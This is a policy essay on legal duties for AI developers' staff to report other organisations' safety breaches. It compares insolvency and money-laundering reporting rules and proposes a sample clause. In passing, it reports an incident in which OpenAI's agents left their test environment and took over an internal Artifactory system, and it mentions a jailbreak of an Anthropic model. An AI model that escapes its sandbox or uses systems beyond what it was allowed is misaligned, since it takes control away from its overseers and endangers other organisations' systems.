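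Under the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license auditors and receive their reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, auditors "may" also refer violations to the federal Attorney General, or to state attorneys general who have asked for such referrals. So if an auditor found that B had skipped tests, it would have to include this in its report to CAISI, but could decide whether to alert a prosecutor.

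The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, and its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act. That bill would require a large developer to have an independent audit every year to check whether it follows its own framework. The Commerce Department, the Attorney General and any state attorney general who opted in would receive the audit report. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the idea.

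The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The verifier would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it decided that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is the American schemes' clearest duty to report another organisation, but its threshold is very high. Skipped tests would seldom meet that threshold, so the government might not learn of them until the next annual audit. A report from A could reach the government months earlier.

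Since developers would pay their own verifiers, a verifier might hesitate to upset a client. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, tries to counter this by requiring the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make, which gives it a good reason to record the problems it finds in writing.

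The Trump administration has also considered a self-regulator. Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, reported in July that officials were discussing an independent body that would vet AI models with help from the industry and answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Eastland and Cook do not say whether members would have to report breaches, either their own or anyone else's.

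FINRA's Rule 4530 requires a brokerage to report certain violations by itself or by people associated with it, generally within 30 days of concluding that they happened. The rule does not require a brokerage to report a competitor's violations. Founders of an AI self-regulator who want members to report each other would therefore have to write that rule themselves rather than copy FINRA's.

### Reporting rivals for advantage

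One objection to making companies report each other is that they will use the duty to harm competitors. A company might report every doubtful sentence in a rival's safety documents, hoping to delay the rival's next release. A company can send far more of these reports than an individual can, and its lawyers can make each one look serious.

One company's warning about another has already led the US government to restrict two AI models. In June 2026 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify withdrawing them. The government then imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic removed public access to them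 worldwide because it had no way to block only foreign users. The controls lasted about two weeks, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

Jassy's motives are hard to guess. Amazon builds its own AI models, so it might gain from a competitor's trouble, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models. Either way, the warning had some substance, since Anthropic later added a safeguard to block the jailbreak. The two companies and the government lacked an agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic is now developing standards for this with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

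The case suggests that officials should worry more about how they handle a company's report on a rival than about why the company made it. A self-interested report can be true, and companies are free to make one today. A duty would lead to more of these reports and give companies an excuse for making them, so the regulator would need to check each one before acting. The FRONTIER Act would help somewhat, because the government could restrict a model on these grounds only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could demand a quick hearing. But a provisional order could last 45 days, a long time for a developer to lose a product because of a competitor's claim.

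Under Part 21, a company must evaluate a problem before reporting it, which is a further safeguard. An AI law could require an executive at A to sign the report and describe what A had checked, and could penalise them for knowingly false statements. It could also require A to keep a record of concerns it decided not to report. If A had reported three rivals and no partners, an inspector could then use the record to check whether its partners had behaved better.

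### Agreeing to stay quiet

The more serious problem is that two organisations may keep quiet about each other's breaches. A duty on organisations leaves the decision to report with the managers who benefit from this silence. A duty on individual staff would make it harder for the organisations to cover for each other.

A fine may not change their minds. Suppose the partnership with B is worth $20 million to A, and A thinks there is a 10% chance that the authorities will ever learn what it knew. If the maximum fine is $1 million, as for a violation of SB 53, silence has an expected cost of $100,000. If the fine is $1 million a day, as in the FRONTIER Act, 60 days of silence would have an expected cost of $6 million, still much less than the partnership is worth. At a 10% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $200 million before A did better by reporting. These figures are invented,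 but the expected cost of silence depends as much on the chance of discovery as on the size of the fine.

Personal penalties would help, because an executive at A would bear all of her own penalty but receive only a small part of the partnership's value. Legislators could also let an AI regulator waive the fine for the first company to admit that it had kept quiet about another's breach. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe offer similar immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, which gives each member a reason to fear that another will confess first.

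It is not clear how common such arrangements would be. Amazon's warning shows that even close business partners do not always protect each other. But the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which gives them plenty of chances to reach understandings about other things.

Protecting the staff who know is probably the best way to raise the chance of discovery. If A ignored a duty to report B, the engineer who found the gap in the records would be one of the few people who could prove that A knew.

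## Who receives the report and who must not be told: the insolvency profession's rules and their use for AI

Whether the duty to report falls on A or on its engineer, the law has to settle who receives the report and whether B may be told about it. UK insolvency practitioners deal with both questions in their ordinary work. They report several kinds of wrongdoing by other people to several different bodies, and with one kind it can be a crime to let the suspect find out.

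An insolvency practitioner takes charge when a company or a person cannot pay their debts. A liquidator, for example, closes down a failed company, sells what it owns and divides the money among its creditors. Practitioners must be authorised by a professional body, according to the *Annual Review of Insolvency Practitioner Regulation 2024* (2025) by the Insolvency Service, the government agency that oversees the profession. There were 1,480 authorised practitioners in 2026, according to *Confidence in the profession*, an article by the insolvency trade association R3. They belong to three professional bodies: the Insolvency Practitioners Association and the chartered accountants' institutes for England and Wales (ICAEW) and for Scotland (ICAS).

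A liquidator has a large advantage over A's engineer because she takes over the failed company's books, so she can often check a suspicion before she reports it.

### What practitioners report, and to whom

| What she reports | Trigger | Recipient | Secrecy | If she stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another practitioner's misconduct | She considers that he has broken the relevant laws and regulations, and his actions discredit the profession | The Complaints Gateway or his professional body | No specific ban on telling him | Possible professional discipline |
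| The conduct of a failed company's directors | The company is insolvent; she needs no suspicion | The Secretary of State | No specific ban on telling them | A fine, and possible discipline |
| Suspected money laundering | She knows or suspects it, or has reasonable grounds to | Her firm's nominated officer, or the National Crime Agency | Tipping off is a crime | A criminal offence, and possible discipline |
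| Other illegality by the company in her charge or by her own firm | She learns of it or suspects it | Management first, then an authority if she thinks it right | She normally tells management | No penalty for a properly considered decision not to go to an authority |

**Other practitioners.** Paragraph 4 of *Statement of Insolvency Practice 1* (2015), a professional standard that R3 publishes, comes closest to having competitors report each other. It has two conditions. The reporter must consider that another practitioner has broken the relevant laws and regulations, and that practitioner's actions must discredit the profession. A single late filing would meet the first condition but probably not the second. The discredit test protects the profession's reputation more than it protects the public, so an AI version would work better if it depended on how dangerous the breach was.

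If both conditions hold, the practitioner "should" report her colleague, but it is not obvious how binding that is. ICAEW's *Insolvency Code of Ethics 2025* (2025) uses "shall" for obligations, but the statement describes its contents as required practice, and regulators may treat a failure to follow it as a disciplinary matter.

The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *Complaints and Whistleblowing* summarises its rules, which require a member to report promptly any facts about another member that she reasonably believes could amount to misconduct. That is close to the threshold for English solicitors. The association also advises members to keep evidence that they reported, which is good advice for anyone who could be penalised for not reporting.

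**Directors.** Under section 7A of the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, a liquidator or other office-holder must report on everyone who was a director of the insolvent company in the three years up to its insolvency. The report is normally due within three months and must describe any conduct that may help the Secretary of State decide whether to seek a director's disqualification. The office-holder must also send any new information as soon as she reasonably can.

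The insolvency practitioner has to report on every director, so a report doesn't in itself imply that anyone did wrong. A similar rule would be very useful for AI. If A and B each had to file a standard form about the other after every joint test, B would learn nothing from knowing that A had sent one. The engineer would only have to answer the questions truthfully, and it would be hard to call her disloyal for that.

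The criminal penalty for not reporting on directors is small. The *Insolvent Companies (Reports on Conduct of Directors) (England and Wales) Rules 2016* set a maximum fine of £1,000 (level 3 on the courts' standard scale), plus a daily fine for continued failure. Professional discipline can cost far more. The Insolvency Service lists a £20,000 fine that the association imposed on a practitioner in 2024 for several breaches, including sending a materially misleading report on a company's directors and failing to tell his firm's money laundering officer about suspicious activity.

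**Money laundering.** Section 330 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* applies to people in regulated businesses, such as banks, insolvency firms and many law firms. A practitioner commits an offence if she knows or suspects that someone is laundering money, or has reasonable grounds to, and does not report it as soon as practicable. She can report it directly to the National Crime Agency or to her firm's nominated officer, who decides whether to send the agency a suspicious activity report. ICAEW warns in its code that there is no minimum amount.

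Someone who fails to report has a defence if she had a reasonable excuse. Lawyers and some other advisers need not report what they learn in legally privileged circumstances. An employee who suspected nothing, but arguably ought to have, also has a defence if her employer never gave her the training that the government specifies. An AI law should copy this training defence, because few engineers could recognise a breach of SB 53 without training.

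The money laundering duty fits reports about other organisations better than the profession's other rules do. It applies to laundering by anyone, whether a client, a rival or a stranger. The practitioner must report even if she cannot name the suspect, provided that what she knows may help to identify him or find the money.

The professional bodies enforce this duty. The association disciplined at least three practitioners in 2024 for breaching section 330. One of them, who paid a £6,500 fine, had failed to report a suspicion of criminal conduct at his first firm and again at its successor. AI staff change employers often, so a law for them would need to make clear whether they must still report a suspicion they left unreported at a previous job.

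**Other illegality.** Section 2390 of the code closely follows the international accountants' standard, which permits reporting where an earlier proposal would have required it. A practitioner who suspects a breach must find out what happened, discuss it with the appropriate level of management, and consider whether further action is needed in the public interest. She may then disclose the breach to an authority, but does not have to. If she has reason to expect an imminent breach that would cause substantial harm, she may go to the authority immediately after considering whether to speak to management first.

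Junior staff on the practitioner's team have a simpler obligation, which is to tell their immediate superior, or the next person up if the superior seems to be involved.

Like the accountants' standard, section 2390 excludes most third parties. It covers only the organisation in the practitioner's charge, her employer, and the people who run or work for either. If a legislature copied the section for AI, its rule would exclude nearly every report about another developer.

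Possible crimes are a partial exception to this freedom to stay silent. An older page of guidance, the Insolvency Service's *Dear insolvency practitioner*, tells practitioners to report potential offences in bankruptcies and compulsory liquidations to the official receiver, a public official who handles insolvencies. But the agency acknowledges on the same page that they have no statutory obligation to report someone who lies to creditors to get a voluntary arrangement approved.

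### Tipping off

A money launderer who hears about a report can move the money or destroy the records. Section 333A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* therefore makes it an offence to reveal that somebody has made a report, or that an investigation into money laundering is under way or in contemplation. The offence has three further elements:

- The information came to the person through a regulated business.
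- The disclosure was likely to prejudice an investigation.
- The person knew or suspected that it was likely to do so.

The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both.

The first case on section 333A to reach England's Court of Appeal shows that a person can commit the offence by doing very little. In June 2018 an investigator from the Serious Fraud Office telephoned William Osmond, a solicitor, about £4 million that had passed through his firm's account towards the purchase of a house in Mayfair. The next day Osmond telephoned the client who had provided the money, and the following week he flew to Malta to discuss the matter with him. The two then worked out how to answer the investigators' questions.

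A jury convicted Osmond of tipping off and of forgery, and he received nine months in prison, suspended for 18 months. The Court of Appeal refused him permission to appeal in *R v William Osmond* (2026). It held that prosecutors need not prove that the disclosure harmed the investigation, only that harm was likely when he made it. The court said that telling the target is "inherently likely to prejudice the investigation" because he may destroy evidence or flee. Osmond also argued that the wider investigation was already public knowledge, but this did not help him because his client had not known that the Mayfair purchase was part of it.

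An AI regulator should worry about the forgery in particular. The investigators had asked Osmond for his letter of engagement, which sets out the terms on which a solicitor acts. No such letter existed, so he wrote one and backdated it by almost five years. If B skipped its tests, it would be similarly tempted to fabricate the results.

#### The exceptions

The offence has several exceptions. Section 333B of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* lets people talk to colleagues in the same firm, and lets some financial institutions talk to others in the same group. Section 333C permits certain other disclosures between institutions. Section 333D, in *Part 7 Money Laundering*, lets a practitioner tell her supervisory authority, or tell anyone if her purpose is to detect, investigate or prosecute a crime. It also lets regulated businesses share information in good faith under a special procedure,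 and lets a professional adviser tell a client about a report to dissuade him from committing an offence.

#### Why the usual advice changes

Under the code, a practitioner who suspects a breach should normally begin by raising it with the managers of the company in her charge. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *Non-compliance with Laws and Regulations* also advises her to raise it inside her own firm before going to outsiders. If there is a real risk of tipping off, however, the association advises her to go to the proper authority without delay and without first informing the other parties.

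An insolvency practitioner can still tell her own firm's nominated officer, because the act allows colleagues to talk, but she must not tell the managers of the company under suspicion, since they may be the launderers. A similar ban in AI would let A's engineer tell A, but it would stop her, and any manager she told, from warning B that a regulator was now involved. That could prevent A from tipping off its partner as a favour. It would also make it risky to follow the NSPE ethics board's advice to ask the other firm for an explanation, unless she asked before anyone had reported.

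A reporter who breaks the ban can also lose her legal protection. British whistleblowing law does not protect a disclosure if the person commits an offence by making it, and the Insolvency Practitioners Association gives tipping off as an example. The law currently protects a worker who takes her concern straight to the organisation at fault. If Parliament created a tipping-off offence for AI, an engineer at A who reported B to a regulator and then told B about the report might face prosecution and lose her claim against A for dismissing her. If the ban carried a civil penalty instead, breaking it would not remove her protection, because the exclusion applies only to offences.

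### A recipient that the whistleblowing law leaves out

The profession tells practitioners to report to bodies that whistleblowing law does not fully recognise. In its guidance, the Insolvency Practitioners Association lists the professional bodies among the "proper authorities" for public interest disclosures, but warns that neither it nor the other professional bodies are prescribed persons.

A practitioner who reports a colleague to his professional body, as Statement 1 requires, must therefore meet the same stricter conditions as someone who reports to the AI Security Institute or a journalist. For example, she must usually have told her employer already.

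The Complaints Gateway might be safer, because the Insolvency Service runs it on behalf of the Secretary of State for Business and Trade, who is a prescribed person. But the association describes that route as one for fraud and other misconduct in relation to companies, and directs such reports to a separate intelligence team. It is not clear that a complaint about a practitioner would count. Her best option is probably to tell her own firm first, since the law protects that disclosure in its own right and it makes a later report to the professional body easier to defend.

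An AI law could easily repeat this mistake. A legislature might designate the body with the best engineers to receive reports and forget to add it to the list in a different statute. The omission would matter more than in insolvency, because A has a valuable partnership to protect and so a stronger motive to punish its engineer.

### How often practitioners report each other

The Gateway received 966 complaints in 2025, up 47% from 656 in 2024, and referred 166 of them (17%) to the professional bodies. According to R3, 4% of the referred complaints, or about seven, came from another insolvency practitioner. In 2024, 13 of the 144 referred complaints did.

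These numbers leave out an unknown share of practitioners' reports. The breakdown by source covers only complaints that the Gateway referred, so it excludes practitioners whose complaints the Gateway rejected or closed, and those who went directly to a colleague's professional body, as Statement 1 allows. The professional bodies opened 110 complaints in 2024 from sources other than the Gateway, but the Insolvency Service does not split them by source. So we can't tell from the published figures how many practitioners report each other, or how many should have. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by recording from the start whether each reporter works for the organisation she reports, for another one in the industry, or for neither.

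Nobody has explained the sharp rise in complaints. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *Response to the Insolvency Service 2025 Annual Review of Insolvency Practitioner Regulation* (2026) suggests that consumer AI tools may have contributed, because people can now produce long, detailed letters with little effort, but it offers no evidence for this. The guess is plausible, and a body that received reports from AI developers' staff should expect long documents that take much more time to check than to write.

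### Where a report about an AI developer could go

The table compares six possible recipients of the engineer's report that B skipped its tests. The assumptions are the same as before: SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both bind B, and the relevant employment law covers the engineer.

| Recipient | Expertise | Power over B | Confidentiality | Protection for the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Legal; may need technical help | Can seek penalties for breaking the framework | Hotline protects the caller's identity during the initial review | Probable, under section 1102.5 |
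| California's Office of Emergency Services | Emergencies | Little here, because skipped tests are not an incident | No clear guarantee | Probable, under section 1102.5; the channel adds none |
| EU's AI Office | General-purpose AI models | Supervises B under the AI Act | Accepts anonymous reports and can reply through a secure inbox | Good, under the Whistleblower Directive |
| UK's AI Security Institute | Testing of advanced models | A testing centre, not an enforcement agency | Would need its own rules | Only on the stricter conditions |
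| An industry or professional body | Potentially the best | Only over its members | Competitors' staff might see the report | Weak, unless a law names the body |
| B itself | Knows whether it ran the tests | Can run them tomorrow | None | Clear in the UK, absent in California |

The AI Office is the strongest candidate to receive reports, because it has knowledge of the models and authority over the companies, and the law protects people who report to it. However, the Directive mostly helps people who work in the EU.

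In California, the Attorney General should receive the report and have a duty to consult technical experts under strict confidentiality. Sending the report to the experts and leaving them to persuade a prosecutor would be worse, because the engineer's protection depends on whom she tells, and telling a technical body outside government might not protect her.

The UK's problem is easier to fix, because the Secretary of State designates prescribed persons by order and could add the AI Security Institute without waiting for a new AI act. The institute might not welcome the role, since developers may be less willing to show their unreleased models to a body that also collects accusations against them. If that proved a serious problem, a separate regulator could receive the reports and ask the institute for advice.

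#### What the Gateway would get wrong

Someone who complains through the Gateway does not need to know which professional body regulates the person she is complaining about, and AI staff would benefit from the same arrangement. A's engineer should not have to decide whether B's conduct is a matter for California, the EU or both. Whichever body she reports to first should be able to pass the report on without reducing her protection.

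The Gateway's approach to evidence would work badly for outsiders' reports about AI. In 2024 it closed 289 complaints, 205 of them because the complainant had not answered a request for more evidence or information. That may be reasonable when a creditor complains about unanswered letters, because the creditor has the letters. A's engineer has only a gap in the shared records, and the evidence that would explain it is at B. If the recipient expected her to supply that evidence, it would close her report. The designated recipient needs the power to demand B's test logs and staff who know which logs to ask for.

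The government's guidance, *How to complain about an insolvency practitioner*, also tells people to complain to the practitioner first. R3 reports that the Gateway closed over half of complaints in 2025 because the complainant had not yet done so. Most complaints come from debtors and creditors, often about poor communication, and many of those probably have a simple answer. The same instruction would be dangerous for a report that somebody is hiding evidence. A recipient for AI reports would have to sort them before replying, so that it did not tell an engineer who suspected concealment to contact B first.

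Several recipients of reports with overlapping jobs can be hard to supervise. The Insolvency Practitioners Association complains that the three professional bodies record their work so differently that readers cannot compare them, and it argues for a single regulator. It has an interest in saying so, because it is the only one of the three that deals only with insolvency. But its example is fair. ICAEW recorded 13 "regulatory orders" in 2025, while the association recorded none because it does not use that kind of penalty.

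### When secrecy helps and when it does harm

Secrecy is most useful when the suspect holds the only good evidence. If B did not run the tests, the proof is in its logs and internal messages, and a week's warning would give B time to run the tests late and present the results as old ones. B could not quietly alter the shared records, because A already has a copy, but B's other records would be at risk until an official told B to preserve them.

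Secrecy also protects the engineer for a while. If B has not heard of the report, it cannot complain to A about her or threaten to end the partnership over it. This protection is weak when few people had access to the facts, because once officials ask B about those particular tests, B may guess that the report came from A.

But secrecy does harm when the other organisation could stop the danger itself. In July 2026 Hugging Face needed to know that somebody had its credentials, and OpenAI needed to know that its agents were outside their test environment. An investigator could have waited a week for either fact, but the agents would have carried on in the meantime. Flaws in widely used tools are similarly urgent. When OpenAI's agents took over an internal copy of Artifactory, its maker, JFrog, needed the details quickly so that it could protect its other customers.

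A ban copied exactly from the money laundering rules would probably not have made Hugging Face's call to OpenAI on 20 July a crime. Hugging Face was trying to find out who had broken in, and the *Part 7 Money Laundering* exceptions cover disclosures made to detect or investigate an offence. Its staff may also have had no reason to think that talking to OpenAI would harm an investigation. But they would have had to work this out during the intrusion, and a cautious lawyer might have told them to say nothing until the police agreed. An AI law should give people in this position an exception they can understand without a lawyer.

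The easiest way to do this is to disclose the danger but not the report. An engineer can tell B that its credentials are on an outside server without adding that she has told the Attorney General. B can then change its passwords, and officials keep most of the benefit of surprise, though a company that hears about a serious problem may suspect that a regulator has heard too.

The law would also have to specify whether A's engineer may ask B questions before she reports. Under section 333A, the offence arises only once someone has made a report or an investigation is being contemplated or is under way. She could therefore ask B about the missing results on Monday and report B on Tuesday, even though B would have had a day to invent them. The Insolvency Practitioners Association describes the offence more broadly, as alerting someone that they are under suspicion, and a practitioner who followed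 that description would not ask before reporting.

For AI, it seems better to let staff ask the other company about a gap in shared records. Many gaps will have an innocent explanation, and two companies that run tests together have to be able to ask each other about the results. An engineer who already has signs of deliberate concealment should report before asking, but official advice to do so is better than a criminal ban on asking first, because it is hard to tell a puzzling gap from a suspicious one.

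### A sample clause

The following clause combines the most useful parts of the insolvency rules with the protections they lack. "The Authority" stands for whichever body the legislature chooses.

> **Reports about other organisations**
>
> 1. A person who works for an AI developer, evaluator or major supplier must report to the Authority if, through that work, she learns facts that she reasonably believes may show a serious breach of a binding safety rule by another organisation.
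>
> 2. She may report directly or through an officer nominated by her employer. The officer must send her report to the Authority within three working days and give her proof of this.
>
> 3. She need not report public facts, facts she knows the Authority already has, or legally privileged information.
>
> 4. For 30 days after a report, nobody who knows of it may reveal it to the organisation concerned if they know or suspect that doing so is likely to lead to evidence being lost or falsified. The Authority may end this period early, and a court may extend it.
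>
> 5. Subsection 4 does not prevent anyone from giving an urgent warning of danger to people, property or computer systems. The warning must not mention the report unless this is necessary to prevent harm.
>
> 6. No employer, and no organisation that a report concerns, may retaliate against a person for a report that she reasonably believed to be true. Whistleblowing law protects a report to the Authority or the nominated officer as it protects a report to a regulator. The Authority must keep the reporter's identity confidential.
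>
> 7. A person who breaks subsection 1, 2 or 4 without a reasonable excuse is liable to a civil penalty. A person who considered the facts carefully and decided in good faith not to report has a reasonable excuse.

A legislature that preferred to allow and protect reporting without requiring it could replace "must" with "may" in subsection 1 and remove the penalty for not reporting. The rest of the provision would still work, so lawmakers can decide where reports go and who may be told about them without first agreeing on whether to punish staff who don't report.

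Suppose the clause is in force when A's engineer notices that several tests are missing from the shared records. She checks A's files for an explanation and asks her counterpart at B, who says that the results are "somewhere" and does not send them. SB 53 requires B to follow its own framework, and the tests were for dangerous capabilities, so she has facts that may show a serious breach. She does not know whether B skipped the tests, but subsection 1 does not require her to know.

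She tells A's nominated officer on a Wednesday. He thinks she is overreacting, and A's head of partnerships agrees. Under the clause he can add his opinion, but he still has to send her report to the Authority by the following Monday. If she has no proof by then that he has sent it, she can send it herself. The clause is deliberately stricter than the money laundering rule, which lets the nominated officer decide whether to pass a suspicion on, because A could lose a partner if it reports B.

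Subsection 4 now stops the head of partnerships from warning B, but only if he suspects that B might falsify results. If he honestly believes that B has nothing to hide, he breaks no rule by mentioning the report. The money laundering offence has the same uncomfortable gap. Here, the Authority could close it by telling A in writing that disclosure might put evidence at risk. He could then hardly claim not to have suspected it.

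The Authority demands B's test logs. If B ran the tests but forgot to share the results, the matter could end within days and take little of B's time. If the logs do not exist, the Authority finds that out before B can write them after the fact. In either case, subsection 6 bars B from suing the engineer in retaliation or cutting off A's access because of her report, though she or A would have to prove that the report was B's reason.

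The urgent warning would apply if the shared records also contained a working password for the system where B stores its unreleased model. The engineer could telephone B's security team at once and tell them to change it. She would not need to mention the missing tests or her report, and waiting for the Authority's permission would give a thief more time.

The clause doesn't stop B from guessing who the source is. If only four people at A worked on the joint test, B can narrow the source down to those four, even if the Authority keeps the engineer's name secret. A routine report, like the one insolvency practitioners make on directors, would protect her better than any secrecy rule. If the Authority required a short form after every joint test, with a question about which planned tests had no results, it would receive the engineer's answer along with everyone else's.

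## Whether a duty brings in more true reports

Changing "may" to "must" in the sample clause would probably bring the Authority more reports. But a report helps only if it describes a real breach that officials don't already know about, and they pick it out from the rest and confirm it. A duty could therefore increase the number of reports but reduce the number of breaches officials find, because checking useless reports would leave them less time for the good ones.

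Nobody appears to have counted the real breaches found before and after a profession changed from allowing reports to requiring them. The evidence is partial and comes from employees, doctors, lawyers and banks.

### Do people obey a duty to report?

The law professors Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel compared duties to report with other incentives in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010). In a series of experimental surveys, they asked a representative panel of employees how likely they would be to report illegal conduct at work under different legal rules, including a duty to report, protection from retaliation, penalties for silence and financial rewards.

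A duty to report worked best for people who already thought the conduct was seriously wrong. Offering them money was unnecessary and sometimes made them less willing to report. People less troubled by the conduct responded more to money, if the amount was large enough.

Supporters' best argument for a duty concerns the engineer at A who feels safe enough to report but decides that B's tests are not her problem. Feldman and Lobel's results weaken that argument, because they suggest that a duty would have the least effect on someone like her. A duty might still change her mind over time, if legal penalties led staff to see silence about another developer's breach as wrong.

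The experiment also measured what people said they would do, and promising to obey a law in a survey is easy when no job is at risk.

Doctors' own accounts suggest that, in real situations, many people ignore a duty to report. DesRoches and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 American doctors in 2010. According to *The opioid‐impaired provider*, 17% knew of an impaired colleague (one whose illness or addiction could make them unsafe to practise). Almost a third of those doctors had not reported the colleague to the relevant authorities, even though, under professional standards, doctors should protect patients from impaired colleagues.

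So about two-thirds did report, which is more than AI regulators could expect if they only allowed staff to report and staff are as afraid as their advocates say. But the rate comes from the answers of a few hundred doctors, some of whom may have exaggerated. The survey also included no doctors without a duty to report, so it cannot show how many would have reported anyway.

More than a third of the doctors surveyed did not agree that they should report impaired colleagues. Their reasons included fear of retribution, a belief that somebody else would or should report, and an expectation that the authorities would do nothing or punish the colleague too harshly.

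A penalty for silence directly addresses only the belief that somebody else will report. The worry that the breaching organisation will be punished too harshly could also be a serious obstacle in AI, because an engineer who thinks B deserves a warning may stay silent if she expects the government to withdraw B's model.

### Illinois lawyers after Himmel

In *In re James H. Himmel* (1988), the Supreme Court of Illinois suspended the lawyer James Himmel for a year because he had not reported another lawyer. The other lawyer had previously represented Himmel's client and had kept settlement money that belonged to her. Himmel negotiated an agreement under which the other lawyer would pay her and she would not report him. A and B might reach a similar agreement.

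In Illinois, many of the serious cases against lawyers now come from reports by lawyers. The state's Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC) investigates complaints against lawyers. One third of the formal complaints it approved in 2013 resulted from lawyers' reports. Only 3% of all grievances that year led to formal charges, and 57% concerned poor relations with clients, such as neglected cases and unreturned calls. Of the formal complaints the ARDC filed, 77% alleged fraud or deceit.

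This is fairly good evidence that professionals who must report each other can supply useful reports, but much weaker evidence that the duty produced them. To credit *Himmel* with the reports, we would need to know how many lawyers reported before 1988, and how that number changed in states whose courts had not punished anyone. The one-third figure is lawyers' share of the cases that went ahead, not the share of their reports that were true.

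The duty has not overwhelmed the regulator with reports, either. The ARDC's *2018 Annual Report* counts 5,029 grievances and describes a decline since 2012. The Illinois State Bar Association's *ARDC Releases 2023 Annual Report* lists 4,575 requests for investigation and 42 formal complaints before the hearing board in 2023. With 96,440 lawyers in the state, that is about one request for every 21 lawyers, including all requests from clients. Part of the reason is probably that Illinois lawyers have to report only what they know, not what they suspect.

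### Why heavy fines can hide the useful reports

Money laundering rules have a lower threshold for reporting and produce far more reports. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) explains how fines for failing to report can lead to so many false alarms that the reports become less useful.

The model has two players, a bank and a government. The bank handles a transfer that may be money laundering. If it pays to monitor the transfer, it gets a high or low signal, which is right more often than not. It then decides whether to file a report, which also has a cost. The government can see whether the bank filed a report but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

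Reports are most useful if the bank files them only after a high signal. But consider its position after a low one. The transfer is probably innocent, but there is a small probability, q, that it is money laundering anyway. If the bank files nothing, the government still has a probability, I₀, of discovering the truth. With a fine of F, silence has an expected cost of q × I₀ × F. A report costs c. The bank therefore reports a transfer that it thinks is innocent when:

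**F > c / (q × I₀)**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a report costs £100 to file, the bank sees a 1% chance that a transfer is money laundering, and the government would discover unreported laundering 10% of the time. Filing is then cheaper than staying silent if the fine is above £100 / (0.01 × 0.10), or £100,000. With a fine of £1 million, silence has an expected cost of £1,000, so the bank pays £100 to file a report that it considers worthless.

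Once the fine passes the limit, the bank reports everything, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing. As fines increase in the model, the chance of prosecuting a launderer first rises, then falls back to where it started. Takáts calls this an "Information Laffer curve", after the idea in economics that very high tax rates can reduce tax revenue. A very low fine also fails, because the bank saves money by not monitoring transfers at all.

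The model also implies that fines for failing to report should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government investigates more harmful crimes harder, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be caught, and a smaller fine is enough to make it report everything. Legislators who are frightened of AI would probably set higher fines for failing to report more harmful breaches.

Takáts proposes lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee would discourage banks from filing reports they do not believe in, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole.

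American figures fit the theory. The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, raised its fines for failures to report from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering, however, declined after peaking in 1999. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports to avoid trouble, whether or not they found the conduct suspicious.

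But these are national totals over a few years that included the attacks of 11 September 2001, which changed what investigators worked on. Nobody can measure money laundering well enough to be sure the amount stayed the same.

An Italian study used better data and reached a more encouraging result. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at banks that the authorities had inspected with changes at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities then took some action. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

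All of these banks already had a duty to report, so the study can't show the effect of introducing one. It does suggest that pressure to report need not make reports worse if the authorities examine how a bank makes its decisions as well as whether it missed something.

### Would A's engineer over-report?

The same calculation applies to A's engineer, but she may lose her job for filing a report, while a bank's compliance officer may spend only an hour or two on one.

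Suppose she values that risk at $50,000 and sees a 20% chance that the authorities will find out both what B did and what she knew. If she has strong evidence and thinks a serious breach is 80% likely, the fine has to exceed $312,500 for reporting to be the better choice for her. If she has only a vague suspicion and thinks a breach is 5% likely, it has to exceed $5 million. These numbers are invented too, but they suggest that a modest civil fine would rarely persuade an unprotected engineer to report anything, let alone to over-report.

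Suppose that good protection and a confidential channel reduce the cost of reporting to $500. A fine above $3,125 is then enough to bring in the strong report, and a fine above $50,000 also brings in the weak one. So the better the protection, the smaller the fine should be, because excellent protection combined with a $1 million fine would lead staff to report almost everything.

A company spends little more than its lawyers' fees to report a rival, so heavy fines for failing to report would give A good reason to report every rival on thin evidence. But A's partnership with B might be worth more than the fines, so A might still not report B.

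Some of the model's assumptions would not hold for a well-designed AI duty. In the model, the government can never see what the bank saw. Under an AI duty, the Authority could phone A's engineer to ask how sure she is, and could later use the shared records to check whether her decision had been reasonable. That makes the sample clause's defence of careful consideration more valuable, because it lets her stay silent about a weak suspicion without being penalised if the suspicion proves correct.

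In the model, a bank is also fined for laundering it missed because it never looked. The sample clause penalises only a person who learns the facts. This is fairer to individuals, but it gives staff no reason to go through the shared records.

### How many reports money laundering duties produce

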